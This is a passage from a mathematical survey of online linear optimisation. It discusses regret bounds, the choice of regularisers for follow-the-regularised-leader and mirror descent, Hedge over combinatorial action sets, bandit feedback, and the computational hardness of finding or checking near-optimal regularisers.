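This guarantee is uninformative for games of realistic length. On the unit ball, where $V=1$, regret never exceeds $2T$, and the bound drops below $2T$ only after about seven trillion rounds. The theorem matters because the constant 6002 doesn't depend on the sets or the dimension. Apart from logarithmic factors, any large gap between mirror descent and the best algorithm must therefore come from a poor choice of regulariser.

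### Removing the logarithm

Even a logarithm of $T$ in the regret bound matters in long games, because $T$ can be exponential in the dimension, and $\log T$ then grows with the dimension. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the logarithm from the $\sqrt T$ regret bound for sets that are symmetric about the origin.

The logarithms came from grouping steps by size, so the new proof makes all steps the same size. Take a step $\ell_t$ with its coin toss, and replace it by a walk of many tiny steps of size $\delta$, forwards and backwards along the direction of $\ell_t$. Stop as soon as the walk is a distance $\|\ell_t\|_L$ from where it began, on either side. By symmetry each side is equally likely, so the endpoint is distributed like the original toss, up to an error that vanishes with $\delta$. Such a walk takes about $(\|\ell_t\|_L/\delta)^2$ tiny steps on average. The whole sum therefore becomes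 a walk of about $m=\sum_t\|\ell_t\|_L^2/\delta^2$ equal steps. The bound for equal steps applies directly and gives

$$V\cdot\delta\cdot\sqrt m\;=\;V\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\ell_t\|_L^2}\,,$$

with no groups to add up. The number of tiny steps is random, but with constant probability it is at most a constant multiple of its average, and this costs only a constant factor.

This bounds the average size of the sum, but the construction of the regulariser starts from the average *square*. The paper combines the two without comment. A standard stopping-time argument justifies this step but introduces another constant. The resulting regulariser has curvature 1 and a range of order the rate squared, so FTRL has regret within a universal constant of the best possible.

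The restriction to symmetric sets leaves out the experts problem, since the simplex isn't symmetric about the origin. Srebro and colleagues regarded symmetry as mostly a matter of convenience, but Gatmiry and colleagues list the extension to general sets as an open direction.

### Two formulas for the best regulariser

Srebro and colleagues give two expressions for a regulariser that achieves their guarantee. One is the conjugate $R$ of the gambler's function $\Psi^*$. The other simply restates the goal. For regret of order $\sqrt T$ it is

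$$\tilde R=\arg\min_{\psi}\;\max_{x\in X}\psi(x),$$

where $\psi$ ranges over all non-negative functions on $X$ that have curvature 1 in the norm dual to the losses. In other words, among all functions that curve enough, take the flattest.

The 2011 paper says that neither is "particularly tractable in general". In the second formula, for example, the unknown is a function of $d$ variables. Storing its values on a grid with 100 points per axis takes $10^{20}$ numbers when $d=10$, and the curvature condition has to hold at every point and in every direction.

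The first formula is hard to compute because the gambler's plan must specify a step for every possible sequence of earlier coins. A plan of 20 steps consists of about a million vectors, a plan of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$, and there is no limit on the length. The profit is a difference of two convex functions of these vectors, which standard methods of convex optimisation can't maximise. Solving this problem gives $\Psi^*$ at only one point $v$. Evaluating $R$ at a single action requires optimising over all $v$, and FTRL then has to minimise $R$ plus the past losses in every round. The formula also requires the constant $C$, whose smallest valid value is, up to a constant factor, the unknown rate.

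Srebro and colleagues add that a regulariser is useful only if each update is quick to compute, so in practice one might prefer a suboptimal regulariser or a different algorithm. They advise looking for a norm $N$ whose square is strongly convex with respect to $N$, and which is at least the norm dual to the losses and at most $c$ times the norm whose unit ball is $X$. The smaller $c$ is, the better the regret bound. This approach gives closed formulas for many familiar sets, but someone has to find the right norm. For arbitrary symmetric sets, Gatmiry and colleagues describe the existence proof as "highly non-constructive", and their alternative algorithm takes time exponential in the dimension to compute a regulariser.

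## For which problems is a fast and near-optimal algorithm known?

For every set that is symmetric about the origin, some regulariser makes FTRL near-optimal, but the proof doesn't produce one that a computer could use. Researchers have instead found good regularisers by hand, one family of sets at a time.

### Balls of standard norms

The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector $x$ is $(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$. It is the sum of the absolute values of the entries when $p=1$, the ordinary length when $p=2$, and the largest absolute value when $p=\infty$. The $\ell_p$ ball is the set of vectors with norm at most 1, which in the plane is a diamond for $p=1$, a disc for $p=2$ and a square for $p=\infty$. Srebro and colleagues study problems where the actions come from an $\ell_p$ ball and the losses from an $\ell_s$ ball.

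The norm dual to the loss norm is then $\ell_q$, where $1/q+1/s=1$. Their rule of placing a well-curved norm $N$ between this norm and that of the action ball gives a regret bound. Suppose that $\|x\|_q\le a\,N(x)$ for every $x$, that $N$ is at most $b$ on the action ball, and that $N^2/2$ has curvature $\kappa$ in the norm $N$. The regulariser $N^2/2$ then has range at most $b^2/2$ on the action ball and curvature at least $\kappa/a^2$ in the $\ell_q$ norm, so the FTRL bound becomes $ab\sqrt{T/\kappa}$. The $\ell_r$ norm has $\kappa=r-1$ for $1<r\le 2$, so the Euclidean norm has $\kappa=1$.

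The easiest case is when $p$ and $s$ are both at most 2. Then $q$ is at least 2, so $\|x\|_q\le\|x\|_2\le\|x\|_p$, and gradient descent has regret at most $\sqrt T$ in any dimension.

The case $p=1$ and $s=\infty$ is a version of the experts problem in which the learner may also bet against an expert. Here $q=1$, so the two given norms coincide, and the square of the $\ell_1$ norm has no curvature in some directions. The Euclidean norm gives $a=\sqrt d$, which is 32 for $d=1{,}024$. A better choice is $r=\ln d/(\ln d-1)$, about 1.17 in this example. The $\ell_1$ norm is at most $e$ times this $\ell_r$ norm, and the bound is $e\sqrt{(\ln d-1)T}$, or about $6.6\sqrt T$. (Hedge on the 2,048 signed coordinates does better by a constant factor, with $3.9\sqrt T$.)

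When $p$ is above 2, the point in the action ball whose coordinates all equal $d^{-1/p}$ has Euclidean length $d^{1/2-1/p}$, so $b$ grows with the dimension. For $p=4$ and $d=10{,}000$ this length is 10, which matches the regret of order $10\sqrt T$ that the adversary forced in the earlier example with these actions.

| Actions | Losses | Norm in between | Regret, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
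| $p\le2$ | $s\le2$ | $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| $p\le q$ | $2<s<\infty$ | $\ell_q$ | $\sqrt{(s-1)T}$, or $\sqrt{T\ln d}$ if smaller |
| $p=1$ | $s=\infty$ | $\ell_r$ with $r$ just above 1 | $\sqrt{T\ln d}$ |
| $p>2$ | $s\le2$ | $\ell_2$ | $d^{1/2-1/p}\sqrt T$ |
| $p>2$ | $s>2$ | $\ell_2$ | $d^{1-1/s-1/p}\sqrt T$ |

In the second row $p$ is also at most 2, because $q$ is. Srebro and colleagues state that their values are optimal up to a factor of 16. The last row of their table assigns the logarithm to losses in the $\ell_1$ ball, which contradicts their first row. The logarithm belongs to losses in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The updates are fast because the regulariser and the constraint treat all coordinates alike, so the minimisation splits into $d$ one-variable problems linked by one or two shared numbers. The same bounds hold for matrices measured by Schatten norms, which are $\ell_p$ norms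 of the singular values, with $d$ replaced by the smaller dimension of the matrix.

### Short games in high dimension

A regulariser that gives optimal regret in long games can do badly in short ones. *On the necessity of adaptive regularisation* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2025) studies actions in the unit $\ell_p$ ball with $p>2$ and losses in the dual ball. If the number of rounds $T$ is at least $d$, the optimal regret is of order $d^{1/2-1/p}\sqrt T$, and half the squared Euclidean norm achieves it. If $T<d$, the optimal regret is of order $T^{1-1/p}$, and the regulariser $\frac1p\sum_i|x_i|^p$ achieves it. This function is flatter than the quadratic near the origin, but its range over the ball is only $1/p$ in every dimension, whereas the quadratic's range is $\frac12d^{1-2/p}$.

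With $p=4$ and $d=10{,}000$ again, regret after 100 rounds is at most 141 for the quadratic and 66 for the flatter function. After a million rounds, the quadratic has the smaller bound, 14,100 compared with 66,000 for the flatter function.

A learner who doesn't know how long the game will last can start with the flatter function and switch once to the quadratic, after 123 rounds in this example. Johnson and colleagues prove that the learner then has the same guarantee, including the constant, as if it had used the quadratic from the start. Switching that early makes the guarantee worse than the flatter function's by a factor of at most a little over two.

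They also prove that no fixed regulariser of the form $\sum_i g(x_i)$ is optimal for both lengths of game, whatever decreasing learning rate the learner uses. In one dimension, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible only if $g$ grows at least quadratically. The sum over $d$ coordinates is then at least a multiple of the squared Euclidean length, so it is very large at the corners of the ball. In a high enough dimension, the adversary can use this to force regret of at least $T/8$. The argument doesn't cover regularisers that combine coordinates in other ways, and it is an open question whether one of those could be optimal for both lengths of game.

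*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on ℓp Balls* (Mayo, 2026) replaces the number of rounds in these bounds with a measure of how much the losses cancel. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of the dual norms of the loss vectors minus the dual norm of their sum. It is zero if all the losses point the same way, and it never exceeds $T$. Mayo's algorithm has regret of order $1+\min\{\Delta^{1-1/p},\,d^{1/2-1/p}\sqrt\Delta\}$ for each fixed $p$, without knowing $T$ or $\Delta$ in advance, and matching lower bounds show that this order is optimal.

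For example, if the loss is the first unit vector in 9,900 rounds and its negative in the other 100, then $\Delta=200$. With $p=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the bound is about 53 before constants, compared with 1,000 for the worst sequence of the same length.

The algorithm begins with a regulariser that depends only on $\|x\|_p$. It shrinks the best action so far towards the origin, multiplying it by $1-e^{-h/\beta}$, where $h$ is the length of the total loss vector and $\beta$ sets the strength of the regulariser, and plays the result. The algorithm adds a quadratic term at most once.

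### Exponential weights over routes and game strategies

When the actions are vectors of zeros and ones, such as the routes through a network, the direct way to run Hedge is to keep a weight for each vector. For some sets of vectors, a shortcut produces exactly the same play without listing them.

Let $S$ be the total loss vector so far, with one entry per coordinate. Hedge gives the vector $v$ the weight $e^{-\eta\langle S,v\rangle}$. Since $v$ contains only zeros and ones, this weight is the product of the numbers $b_k=e^{-\eta S_k}$ over the coordinates $k$ where $v$ has a one. So $d$ numbers determine all the weights. The learner plays the weighted average of the vectors, and the $k$-th entry of that average is the share of the total weight that lies on vectors using coordinate $k$. To compute it, the learner needs only the sum

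$$K(b)=\sum_v\;\prod_{k:\,v_k=1}b_k .$$

Setting $b_k$ to zero removes every vector that uses coordinate $k$ from the sum $K$, so those vectors' share of the total weight is one minus the ratio of the sum with $b_k=0$ to the full sum. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, call $K$ a kernel and evaluate it $d+1$ times per round.

On the road with 30 stages of two alternatives each, every route uses exactly one alternative per stage, so the learner can compute $K$ by adding the two numbers $b$ within each stage and multiplying the 30 sums. This takes 30 additions and 29 multiplications instead of a sum over a billion routes. In any network without cycles, the learner can work backwards from the destination. To get the total weight of all routes from a junction, it multiplies the $b$ of each segment leaving the junction by the total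 weight at that segment's far end, then adds the products.

Extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and may have hidden information, as in poker, allow a similar calculation. A player's strategy is a vector with one entry for each action at each decision point, equal to the product of the player's own probabilities along the path to that action. Expected payoffs are linear in this vector, and its extreme points are the deterministic strategies, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the game. For a decision point $j$, the kernel satisfies

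$$K_j=\sum_{a}b_{ja}\prod_{j'}K_{j'},$$

where $j'$ runs over the decision points that can come next after action $a$. One pass up the tree evaluates the sum, and Farina and colleagues organise the $d+1$ evaluations so that a whole round takes time linear in the number of actions in the tree.

Their regret is of order $\sqrt{QT\ln A}$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions at any decision point and $Q$ is the maximum number of vector entries that a deterministic strategy can set to one. Earlier linear-time methods had bounds proportional to $Q$ instead of $\sqrt Q$, so for $Q=10{,}000$ the improvement is a factor of 100.

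The same algorithm is a form of mirror descent. Its regulariser is the dilated entropy, which adds up the entropies of the player's choices at all decision points, each multiplied by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) proves that this regulariser's ratio of range to curvature is the logarithm of the number of deterministic strategies, and that no regulariser can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses of dilated entropies measured curvature in the $\ell_1$ norm and got ratios that grew with $Q^2$, in one case with a further factor exponential in the depth of the tree. Fan and colleagues had to design a norm for the game tree to show how good the regulariser was using the standard regret bound.

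Whether the shortcut is fast depends entirely on how easily the sum $K$ can be computed. For spanning trees of a graph, $K$ is a determinant, which is easy to compute. Farina and colleagues list permutations as another case, but there $K$ is the permanent of a matrix, which known polynomial-time methods can only approximate.

### Where exponential weights falls short

Hedge can run fast and still have regret far from optimal. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012) prove this in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, using an action set whose $d$ coordinates are split into two halves. The learner chooses any $d/4$ coordinates from the first half and one of two blocks of $d/4$ coordinates from the second. The adversary can assign a loss of up to 1 to each chosen coordinate.

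One adversary alternates between putting the maximum loss on the first block and on the second block. The choice of block changes the loss by $d/4$ in a single round, and a Hedge learner with a large $\eta$ moves its weight to the block that will have the higher loss next. Its regret is at least $\frac{Td}{16}\tanh(\eta d/8)$. Another adversary gives some coordinates in the first half slightly lower losses than the rest. If $\eta$ is small, Hedge learns this too slowly, and its regret is at least $\min\{d\ln2/(12\eta),\,Td/12\}$. The best choice of $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{dT}$, and the regret is still at least $0.01\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ when $T\ge d$.

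The remedy, which Audibert and colleagues credit to Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen, is mirror descent on the average action, with the entropy $\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$ taken over coordinates instead of whole vectors. If every action has exactly $m$ ones, its regret is of order $m\sqrt{T\ln(d/m)}$, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order on every such set. In the two-part example $m=d/2$, so the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, which is smaller than Hedge's by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. Each update minimises a convex function over the convex hull of the actions. This takes polynomial time if a polynomial number of linear constraints describes the hull, as it does for rankings and for paths in networks without cycles. For paths in general networks, no such description is available.

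This is consistent with the result that Hedge is always within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the best possible regret, because the loss sets differ. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* requires the total loss of every action to lie between $-1$ and 1. The adversary then can't make the choice of a block worth $d/4$ times as much as the choice of a single coordinate, so one learning rate can work for both.

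Under that restriction, the remaining gap of $\sqrt{\log d}$ does occur for some sets, such as the family of all ways to choose $m$ items out of $d$, with $m$ between $\log d$ and $\sqrt d$. Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{mT\ln(d/m)}$ there, while the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{mT}$. The paper reaches the optimum with a regulariser constructed for this family, $\sum_i\big(x_i^2+\frac1m x_i\ln x_i\big)$.

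### Predicting the entries of a matrix

Suppose $M$ users rate $N$ films. In each round the adversary names a user and a film, the learner predicts a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is linear in the prediction. The benchmark is the best sign matrix with entries $u_iv_j$, where $u_i$ is a sign for user $i$ and $v_j$ is a sign for film $j$.

Srebro and colleagues use the unit ball of the max-norm as the action set. This ball consists of the matrices $UV^\top$ where every row of $U$ and $V$ has length at most 1. Up to a factor of two, it is the convex hull of the sign matrices. They write each matrix as a combination of sign matrices and use the square of a near-$\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients as regulariser. The average regret per round is of order $\sqrt{(M+N)/T}$.

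Hedge, with an entropy over the $2^{M+N}$ choices of signs, has total regret of the same order, at most $\sqrt{2\ln2\,(M+N)T}$. For 1,000 users and 1,000 films, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 277,000 rounds, which is less than a third of the million entries. However, Hedge needs about $10^{602}$ weights. The shortcut for routes doesn't help, because the weight of a choice of signs is $\exp(-\eta\sum_{ij}S_{ij}u_iv_j)$. Every user's sign interacts with every film's sign, and the sum over all choices doesn't factor. Even finding the best signs for known losses is NP-hard.

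Semidefinite programming, which is linear optimisation over matrices without negative eigenvalues, avoids the problem by enlarging the action set. If $u$ and $v$ are joined into one vector $z$ with $M+N$ entries, the matrix $zz^\top$ has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. The learner may play any symmetric matrix $A$ with these two properties, and predicts with the entry of $A$ for the named user and film. The new set has a simple description. It also includes every sign matrix, so low regret on it implies low regret against the best sign matrix.

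Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz used this approach in 2012 with a matrix version of entropy, and their regret was optimal up to logarithmic factors. In 2014 Christiano removed the logarithm with the regulariser $-\ln\det(A+I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the problem here, a short calculation shows why it works:

- **Range.** The eigenvalues of $A$ are non-negative and add up to $M+N$, so $\ln\det(A+I)$ lies between 0 and $(M+N)\ln2$.
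- **Curvature.** Let $B=A+I$, and move $A$ in a direction $H$. The second derivative of the regulariser is the sum of the squared entries of $G=B^{-1/2}HB^{-1/2}$. Each row of $B^{1/2}$ has length $\sqrt2$, because the diagonal of $B$ consists of twos. Since $H=B^{1/2}GB^{1/2}$, no entry of $H$ can exceed twice the square root of that sum. The curvature is therefore at least ¼, measured by the largest entry of $H$.

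The FTRL bound is then $\sqrt{8\ln2\,(M+N)T}$, exactly twice the bound for Hedge, and each update is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. The regulariser works because any distribution over sign vectors whose average $zz^\top$ is $A$ has entropy at most $\frac12\ln\det(A+I)$ plus a constant times $M+N$. The learning rate absorbs the factor ½, and adding a constant to a regulariser doesn't change what FTRL plays. Christiano replaced an entropy that nobody can compute with an upper bound that is easy to compute, so the learner does nearly as well as the best sign matrix even though it can't find that matrix.

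### Why these cases give no general recipe

Every fast and near-optimal algorithm found so far uses a function with a small range and enough curvature, and a fast way to minimise the sum of that function and a linear loss. Finding the function and minimising the sum quickly both relied on a formula specific to the sets, such as an inequality between norms, a recursion along a tree or a bound on an entropy. Arbitrary convex sets that the learner knows only through an oracle have no such formula.

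The formulas also don't carry over to similar problems. Replacing spanning trees with permutations turns a determinant into a permanent. Changing only the loss set took Hedge's regret from nearly optimal to a factor of $\sqrt d$ above optimal.

Good regularisers for two sets don't easily combine into one for a third, either. Srebro and colleagues consider the unit ball of the sum of two norms, such as the $\ell_1$ norm plus the Euclidean norm, which statisticians use to favour vectors with few large entries. This ball lies inside the unit balls of both norms, so a regulariser for either one still works. But the regret bound may be loose because the new set is smaller, and they leave the true values to further work.

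### When the learner sees only its own loss

Under bandit feedback, the learner observes only its loss $\langle x_t,\ell_t\rangle$, not the loss vector $\ell_t$. It must choose actions partly to gain information, so a fast algorithm needs a good way to randomise as well as a good regulariser. *Towards Minimax Policies for Online Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade, 2012) gives a fast, near-optimal algorithm for actions in the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and losses in the $\ell_1$ ball.

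Their algorithm keeps an average action $a$ inside the cube. In most rounds it plays a random corner, choosing each coordinate's sign independently so that the mean is $a$. With a small probability $\gamma$ it plays a random unit vector with a random sign instead. If $x$ is the action played and $P$ is the average of $xx^\top$ under this random choice, then $P^{-1}x\langle x,\ell\rangle$ is an estimate of the loss vector that is correct on average. The learner feeds the estimates to mirror descent with the regulariser

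$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big[(1+x_i)\ln(1+x_i)+(1-x_i)\ln(1-x_i)\big].$$

The regret is at most $2d\sqrt{3T\ln2}$, which is optimal up to a constant, and the computing time per round is linear in $d$. For $d=100$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 288,000, roughly 29 times the bound of 10,000 for a learner who sees the whole loss vector.

Exponential weights over the corners of the cube can run in polynomial time, although Bubeck and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether it could. The weights factor, as they do for routes. If $Z$ is the total of the estimated losses, the weight of a corner $x$ is the product over coordinates of $e^{-\eta Z_ix_i}$, so the algorithm can draw a corner by drawing each sign independently, with mean $\tanh(-\eta Z_i)$. The vector of these means is exactly the average action that mirror descent computes with the regulariser above, so the two algorithms differ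 only in how they explore.

For general action sets, Bubeck and colleagues explore with the points where the set touches the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Combined with exponential weights, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln N}$ for any set of $N$ actions. Computing the ellipsoid can also be hard. If the set is given as a list of points, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ellipsoid that is good enough. If it is given as an intersection of half-spaces, finding one within a constant factor of the smallest is NP-hard in general, and the ellipsoids that can be found quickly make the regret grow somewhat faster with $d$.

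## Can the best regulariser be computed for any given problem?

Instead of seeking a formula, Gatmiry and colleagues give a general algorithm that computes a regulariser from an action set $X$ and a loss set $L$, both convex and symmetric about the origin. With this regulariser, the regret of FTRL is within a universal constant factor of the best possible. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the dimension. It assumes that each set contains a ball of radius $r$ around the origin and lies inside a ball of radius $R$. It also needs a linear optimisation oracle for $L$, which computes the norm $\|z\|$, the largest change in loss that a move $z$ can cause.

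The goal, as Srebro and colleagues formulated it, is to find a function with the smallest range among all functions with curvature 1 in this norm. The unknown is a whole function, so the algorithm has to reduce it to a finite list of numbers.

### Smoothing the ideal regulariser

Let $C$ be the rate of the instance. By the existence theorem, there is an ideal regulariser $f_0$ with curvature 1 and a range of order $C^2$. Nobody can compute $f_0$, but its existence is enough because the algorithm only has to search a family of functions that contains a good approximation of it.

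The copy will record the value, slope and curvature of the function at finitely many points. This works badly if the function has kinks, or slopes that grow without limit as those of the entropy do at the edge of the simplex. The proof therefore replaces $f_0(x)$ by the average of $f_0(x+\sigma g)$, where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Averaging turns a kink like that of $|x|$ at zero into a smooth bend whose second derivative is at most $0.8/\sigma$. It also preserves the curvature, since every shifted copy of $f_0$ satisfies the strong convexity inequality and so does their average. (The noise can leave $X$, but $f_0(sx)=s^2f_0(x)$ for every number $s$, so the curvature is the same everywhere.)

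Adding more noise makes the function smoother but increases its range. The paper chooses $\sigma=r/d^{1/4}$, for which its own bound on the range grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The noise has typical length $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the smaller choice $\sigma=r/\sqrt d$ keeps the range within a constant factor of $C^2$. This choice increases the bounds on the derivatives by powers of $d$, which affects only the hidden constant in the running time.

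### Building the function from pieces

After smoothing, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) changes by at most some amount $M$ per unit of distance. Place a fine grid of points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ over $X$, and at each point define the piece

$$p_i(x)=a_i+\langle b_i,x-x_i\rangle+\tfrac12(x-x_i)^\top H_i(x-x_i)-\tfrac M3|x-x_i|^3 ,$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $H_i$ are the value, gradient and Hessian at $x_i$. The approximation is the maximum of all the pieces.

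The cubic term ensures that the maximum at any point comes from a piece centred nearby. A quadratic that matches a function at $x_i$ can be wrong by up to $\frac M6|x-x_i|^3$ in either direction, so a piece from far away might overshoot and determine the maximum. For example, let $f(x)=x^2+x^3/6$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, where $M=1$. The quadratic that matches $f$ at $x=1$ equals 2.17 at $x=-1$, where $f$ is 0.83. Subtracting the cubic term lowers it to $-0.5$. In general, with this term, every piece lies below the function by at least $\frac M6|x-x_i|^3$ and at most $\frac M2|x-x_i|^3$.

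The cubic term also reduces a piece's curvature away from its centre. At least half of the curvature remains within a distance proportional to $1/M$, so the grid spacing must be smaller than that.

### The convex program

The algorithm doesn't know the smoothed function, so it treats all the $a_i$, $b_i$ and $H_i$ as unknowns. In ten dimensions that is 66 numbers per grid point. It minimises the largest $a_i$ subject to these constraints:

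- For every pair of grid points, $p_i(x_j)+\frac{15M}{96}|x_i-x_j|^3\le a_j$. This keeps distant pieces below the nearby one.
- The values, gradients and Hessians stay within fixed bounds.
- Every $H_i$ satisfies $z^\top H_iz\ge\|z\|^2$ for all $z$. This is the curvature requirement.

The program is convex because the grid points are fixed and each constraint is linear in the unknowns. The smoothed ideal regulariser satisfies all the constraints, so the program has a solution. Any solution gives a function with curvature at least ½ and range of order $C^2$. The program printed in the paper instead requires $z^\top H_iz\ge\alpha$ for all $z$ in the loss set, which no matrix satisfies because the loss set contains zero, but the lemmas use the version above.

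The factor $\frac{15}{96}$ is slightly smaller than the $\frac{16}{96}$ that the smoothed regulariser achieves, so there is a small ball of solutions around that regulariser. The solver needs this ball to find a solution.

The bounds in the program depend on $C$, which the theorem takes as given but nobody knows in advance. The rate lies between roughly $r^2$ and $R^2$, so the learner can guess $r^2$, $2r^2$, $4r^2$ and so on until the program has a solution. With $R/r=10$ this takes about eight attempts. The first guess that works also gives the rate up to a constant factor.

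### Checking curvature, and the total cost

The curvature requirement imposes one constraint for every direction $z$, so there are infinitely many constraints. A cutting-plane method can handle them. It keeps a region that must contain a solution, tests a point in the middle, and, if the point violates a constraint, uses that constraint to cut away part of the region. A separation oracle finds the violated constraint.

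Gatmiry and colleagues build this oracle by brute force. For each direction $z$ in a fine net on the unit sphere, the linear optimisation oracle computes $\|z\|$, and the algorithm compares $\|z\|^2$ with $z^\top H_iz$. If the required inequality fails for some $z$, it serves as the cut, since it is linear in $H_i$.

The grid has $N=(dR/r)^{O(d)}$ points. The cutting-plane method asks for an accuracy that shrinks as a power of $1/N$, and a net of directions that fine has $N^{O(d)}$ points. The total preprocessing time is therefore

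$$\Big(\frac{dR}{r}\Big)^{O(d^2)} .$$

With $d=10$ and $R/r=10$, this is $10^{200}$ steps even if the hidden constant is 1. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $10^{174}$ years.

The constants in the proof are much worse. The proof uses a grid with spacing equal to a small constant times $r^6/(R^6C^6d^{5/2})$. For actions in a ball of radius 10 and losses in the unit ball, where $C=10$, this gives at least $10^{155}$ grid points in ten dimensions and about $10^{28}$ in two dimensions.

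The square in the exponent looks avoidable. For the regret bound, the curvature only has to be right within a constant factor, and a net whose fineness is a fixed power of $r/(dR)$ is enough to ensure this. One could write down the constraints for this net at the start, $(dR/r)^{O(d)}$ of them for each grid point, and solve the resulting program in time polynomial in its size. The running time would then be $(dR/r)^{O(d)}$, which is still exponential in $d$.

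The preprocessing doesn't depend on the number of rounds, unlike the backward recursion, although the recursion's table is smaller for short games.

After preprocessing, each round of FTRL minimises the past losses plus the regulariser over $X$. This takes on the order of $d^2$ membership queries, up to logarithmic factors. The abstract describes this phase as efficient, but the count leaves out the computation needed to evaluate the regulariser. Each evaluation is a maximum over the stored pieces. With a hidden constant of 1, the ten-dimensional example has $10^{20}$ pieces, or $6.6\times10^{21}$ stored numbers. Only pieces near the point being evaluated matter, but the grid is so fine that exponentially many pieces are near every point.

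The algorithm is therefore efficient only when the dimension is a fixed constant. Its value is mainly theoretical, in that it reduces finding a near-optimal regulariser to a finite calculation for every pair of symmetric sets.

### Why checking curvature is hard

The brute-force check of directions raises the question of whether something faster exists. For a fixed loss $\ell$, the largest value of $\langle z,\ell\rangle$ over all $z$ with $z^\top Hz\le1$ is $\sqrt{\ell^\top H^{-1}\ell}$. The curvature requirement therefore says exactly that

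$$\max_{\ell\in L}\;\ell^\top H^{-1}\ell\;\le\;1 .$$

Checking the curvature of a quadratic regulariser $\frac12 x^\top Hx$ means maximising a convex quadratic function over the loss set. For $\frac12|x|^2$, where $H$ is the identity, the curvature is one divided by the squared length of the longest loss vector, so checking even this simplest regulariser requires finding that length.

Bhattiprolu, Lee and Naor (2022), in *A Framework for Quadratic Form Maximization over Convex Sets through Non-Convex Relaxations*, show that this can take exponentially many queries. Their construction, taken from earlier work by Brieden and others, is a unit ball with two hidden spikes. It is the convex hull of the ball and two opposite points $\pm s$, which lie in a random direction at distance $\rho > 1$ from the origin.

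A membership query can reveal a spike only if it tests a point close to the spike's direction, because a point $v$ outside the unit ball can belong to the spiked body only if $|\langle v/|v|,s\rangle|>1$. For a random $s$, this inner product is approximately normal with standard deviation $\rho/\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\rho=10$, it must be more than ten standard deviations from its mean, which has probability $1.5\times10^{-23}$. After $10^{20}$ queries, the chance of having found the spike is at most about 0.15 per cent. Yet the plain quadratic has curvature 1 if the loss set is the ball and 0.01 if it is the spiked body.

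In general, Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, $\exp(d^{\varepsilon})$ membership queries are too few to tell the two cases apart, even though the largest squared length differs between them by a factor of order $d^{1-\varepsilon}$. Longer spikes are easier to find, so a larger gap comes with a weaker lower bound on the number of queries. Gatmiry and colleagues restate the theorem with $\exp(d^{1-\varepsilon})$ queries and a gap of $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ in length rather than squared length, which is stronger than the original result. The correct version still gives an exponential lower bound with a large gap.

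The theorem concerns a membership oracle, whereas the algorithm uses a linear optimisation oracle for the losses. The spikes are hard to detect with that oracle too. For a unit vector $z$, the largest value of $\langle z,\ell\rangle$ is the larger of 1 and $|\langle z,s\rangle|$, so the oracle returns the same value as for the ball unless $z$ is close to the spike's direction.

### "NP-hard" or "exponentially many queries"?

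Gatmiry and colleagues state in their abstract, including the version in the 2025 conference proceedings, that checking strong convexity is NP-hard. But the theorem in the text is the query bound, which is a different kind of result.

A query bound limits what an algorithm can learn about a set it can access only through an oracle. The bound needs no unproved assumption and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries. But it doesn't apply to an explicitly described set, where an algorithm can read the spikes from the description. NP-hardness does apply to explicit descriptions, but it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP.

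The abstract's statement is nevertheless true, for a reason the paper doesn't give. Suppose the losses fill the cube $[-1,1]^d$. Checking a regulariser $\frac12x^\top Hx$ then means maximising $\ell^\top H^{-1}\ell$ over the cube. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that maximising a convex quadratic over the cube is NP-hard. This problem includes maximum cut, which is the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

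This kind of hardness hardly matters for regret. The survey also presents Nesterov's theorem that the value of a semidefinite program, solvable in polynomial time, is always within a factor of $\pi/2$ of the true maximum. An algorithm can thus determine the curvature up to a factor of 1.57, which worsens the regret bound by a factor of at most 1.25 because the bound depends on the square root of the curvature. The query bound is a more serious obstacle because it rules out even rough approximations.

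### Is finding a good regulariser also hard?

Gatmiry and colleagues say their lower bound shows that exponential time is "in some sense" necessary. But they note that an algorithm might find the best regulariser without being able to check the curvature of arbitrary functions, and they leave this question open.

With hidden spikes, a near-optimal regulariser is easy to find even though checking one is hard. Suppose the action set is the unit ball and the loss set is either the unit ball or the spiked body. The plain quadratic is near-optimal in both cases. With spikes, its regret bound is $\rho\sqrt T$, and an adversary who chooses between $s$ and $-s$ by a coin toss each round forces a regret of about $0.8\rho\sqrt T$. Only the learning rate depends on $\rho$, and the learner can lower the rate when long losses appear.

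Other action sets make finding hard as well. Neither paper contains the following argument, but it needs only the spike construction. Keep the spiked loss set, and let $X$ be the set of vectors $x$ with $|x|\le1$ and $|\langle x,s\rangle|\le1$. A learner who knows $s$ can use the regulariser

$$\tfrac12|x|^2+\tfrac12\langle x,s\rangle^2 .$$

Its range is at most 1 and its curvature is at least 1, so FTRL has regret at most $\sqrt{2T}$.

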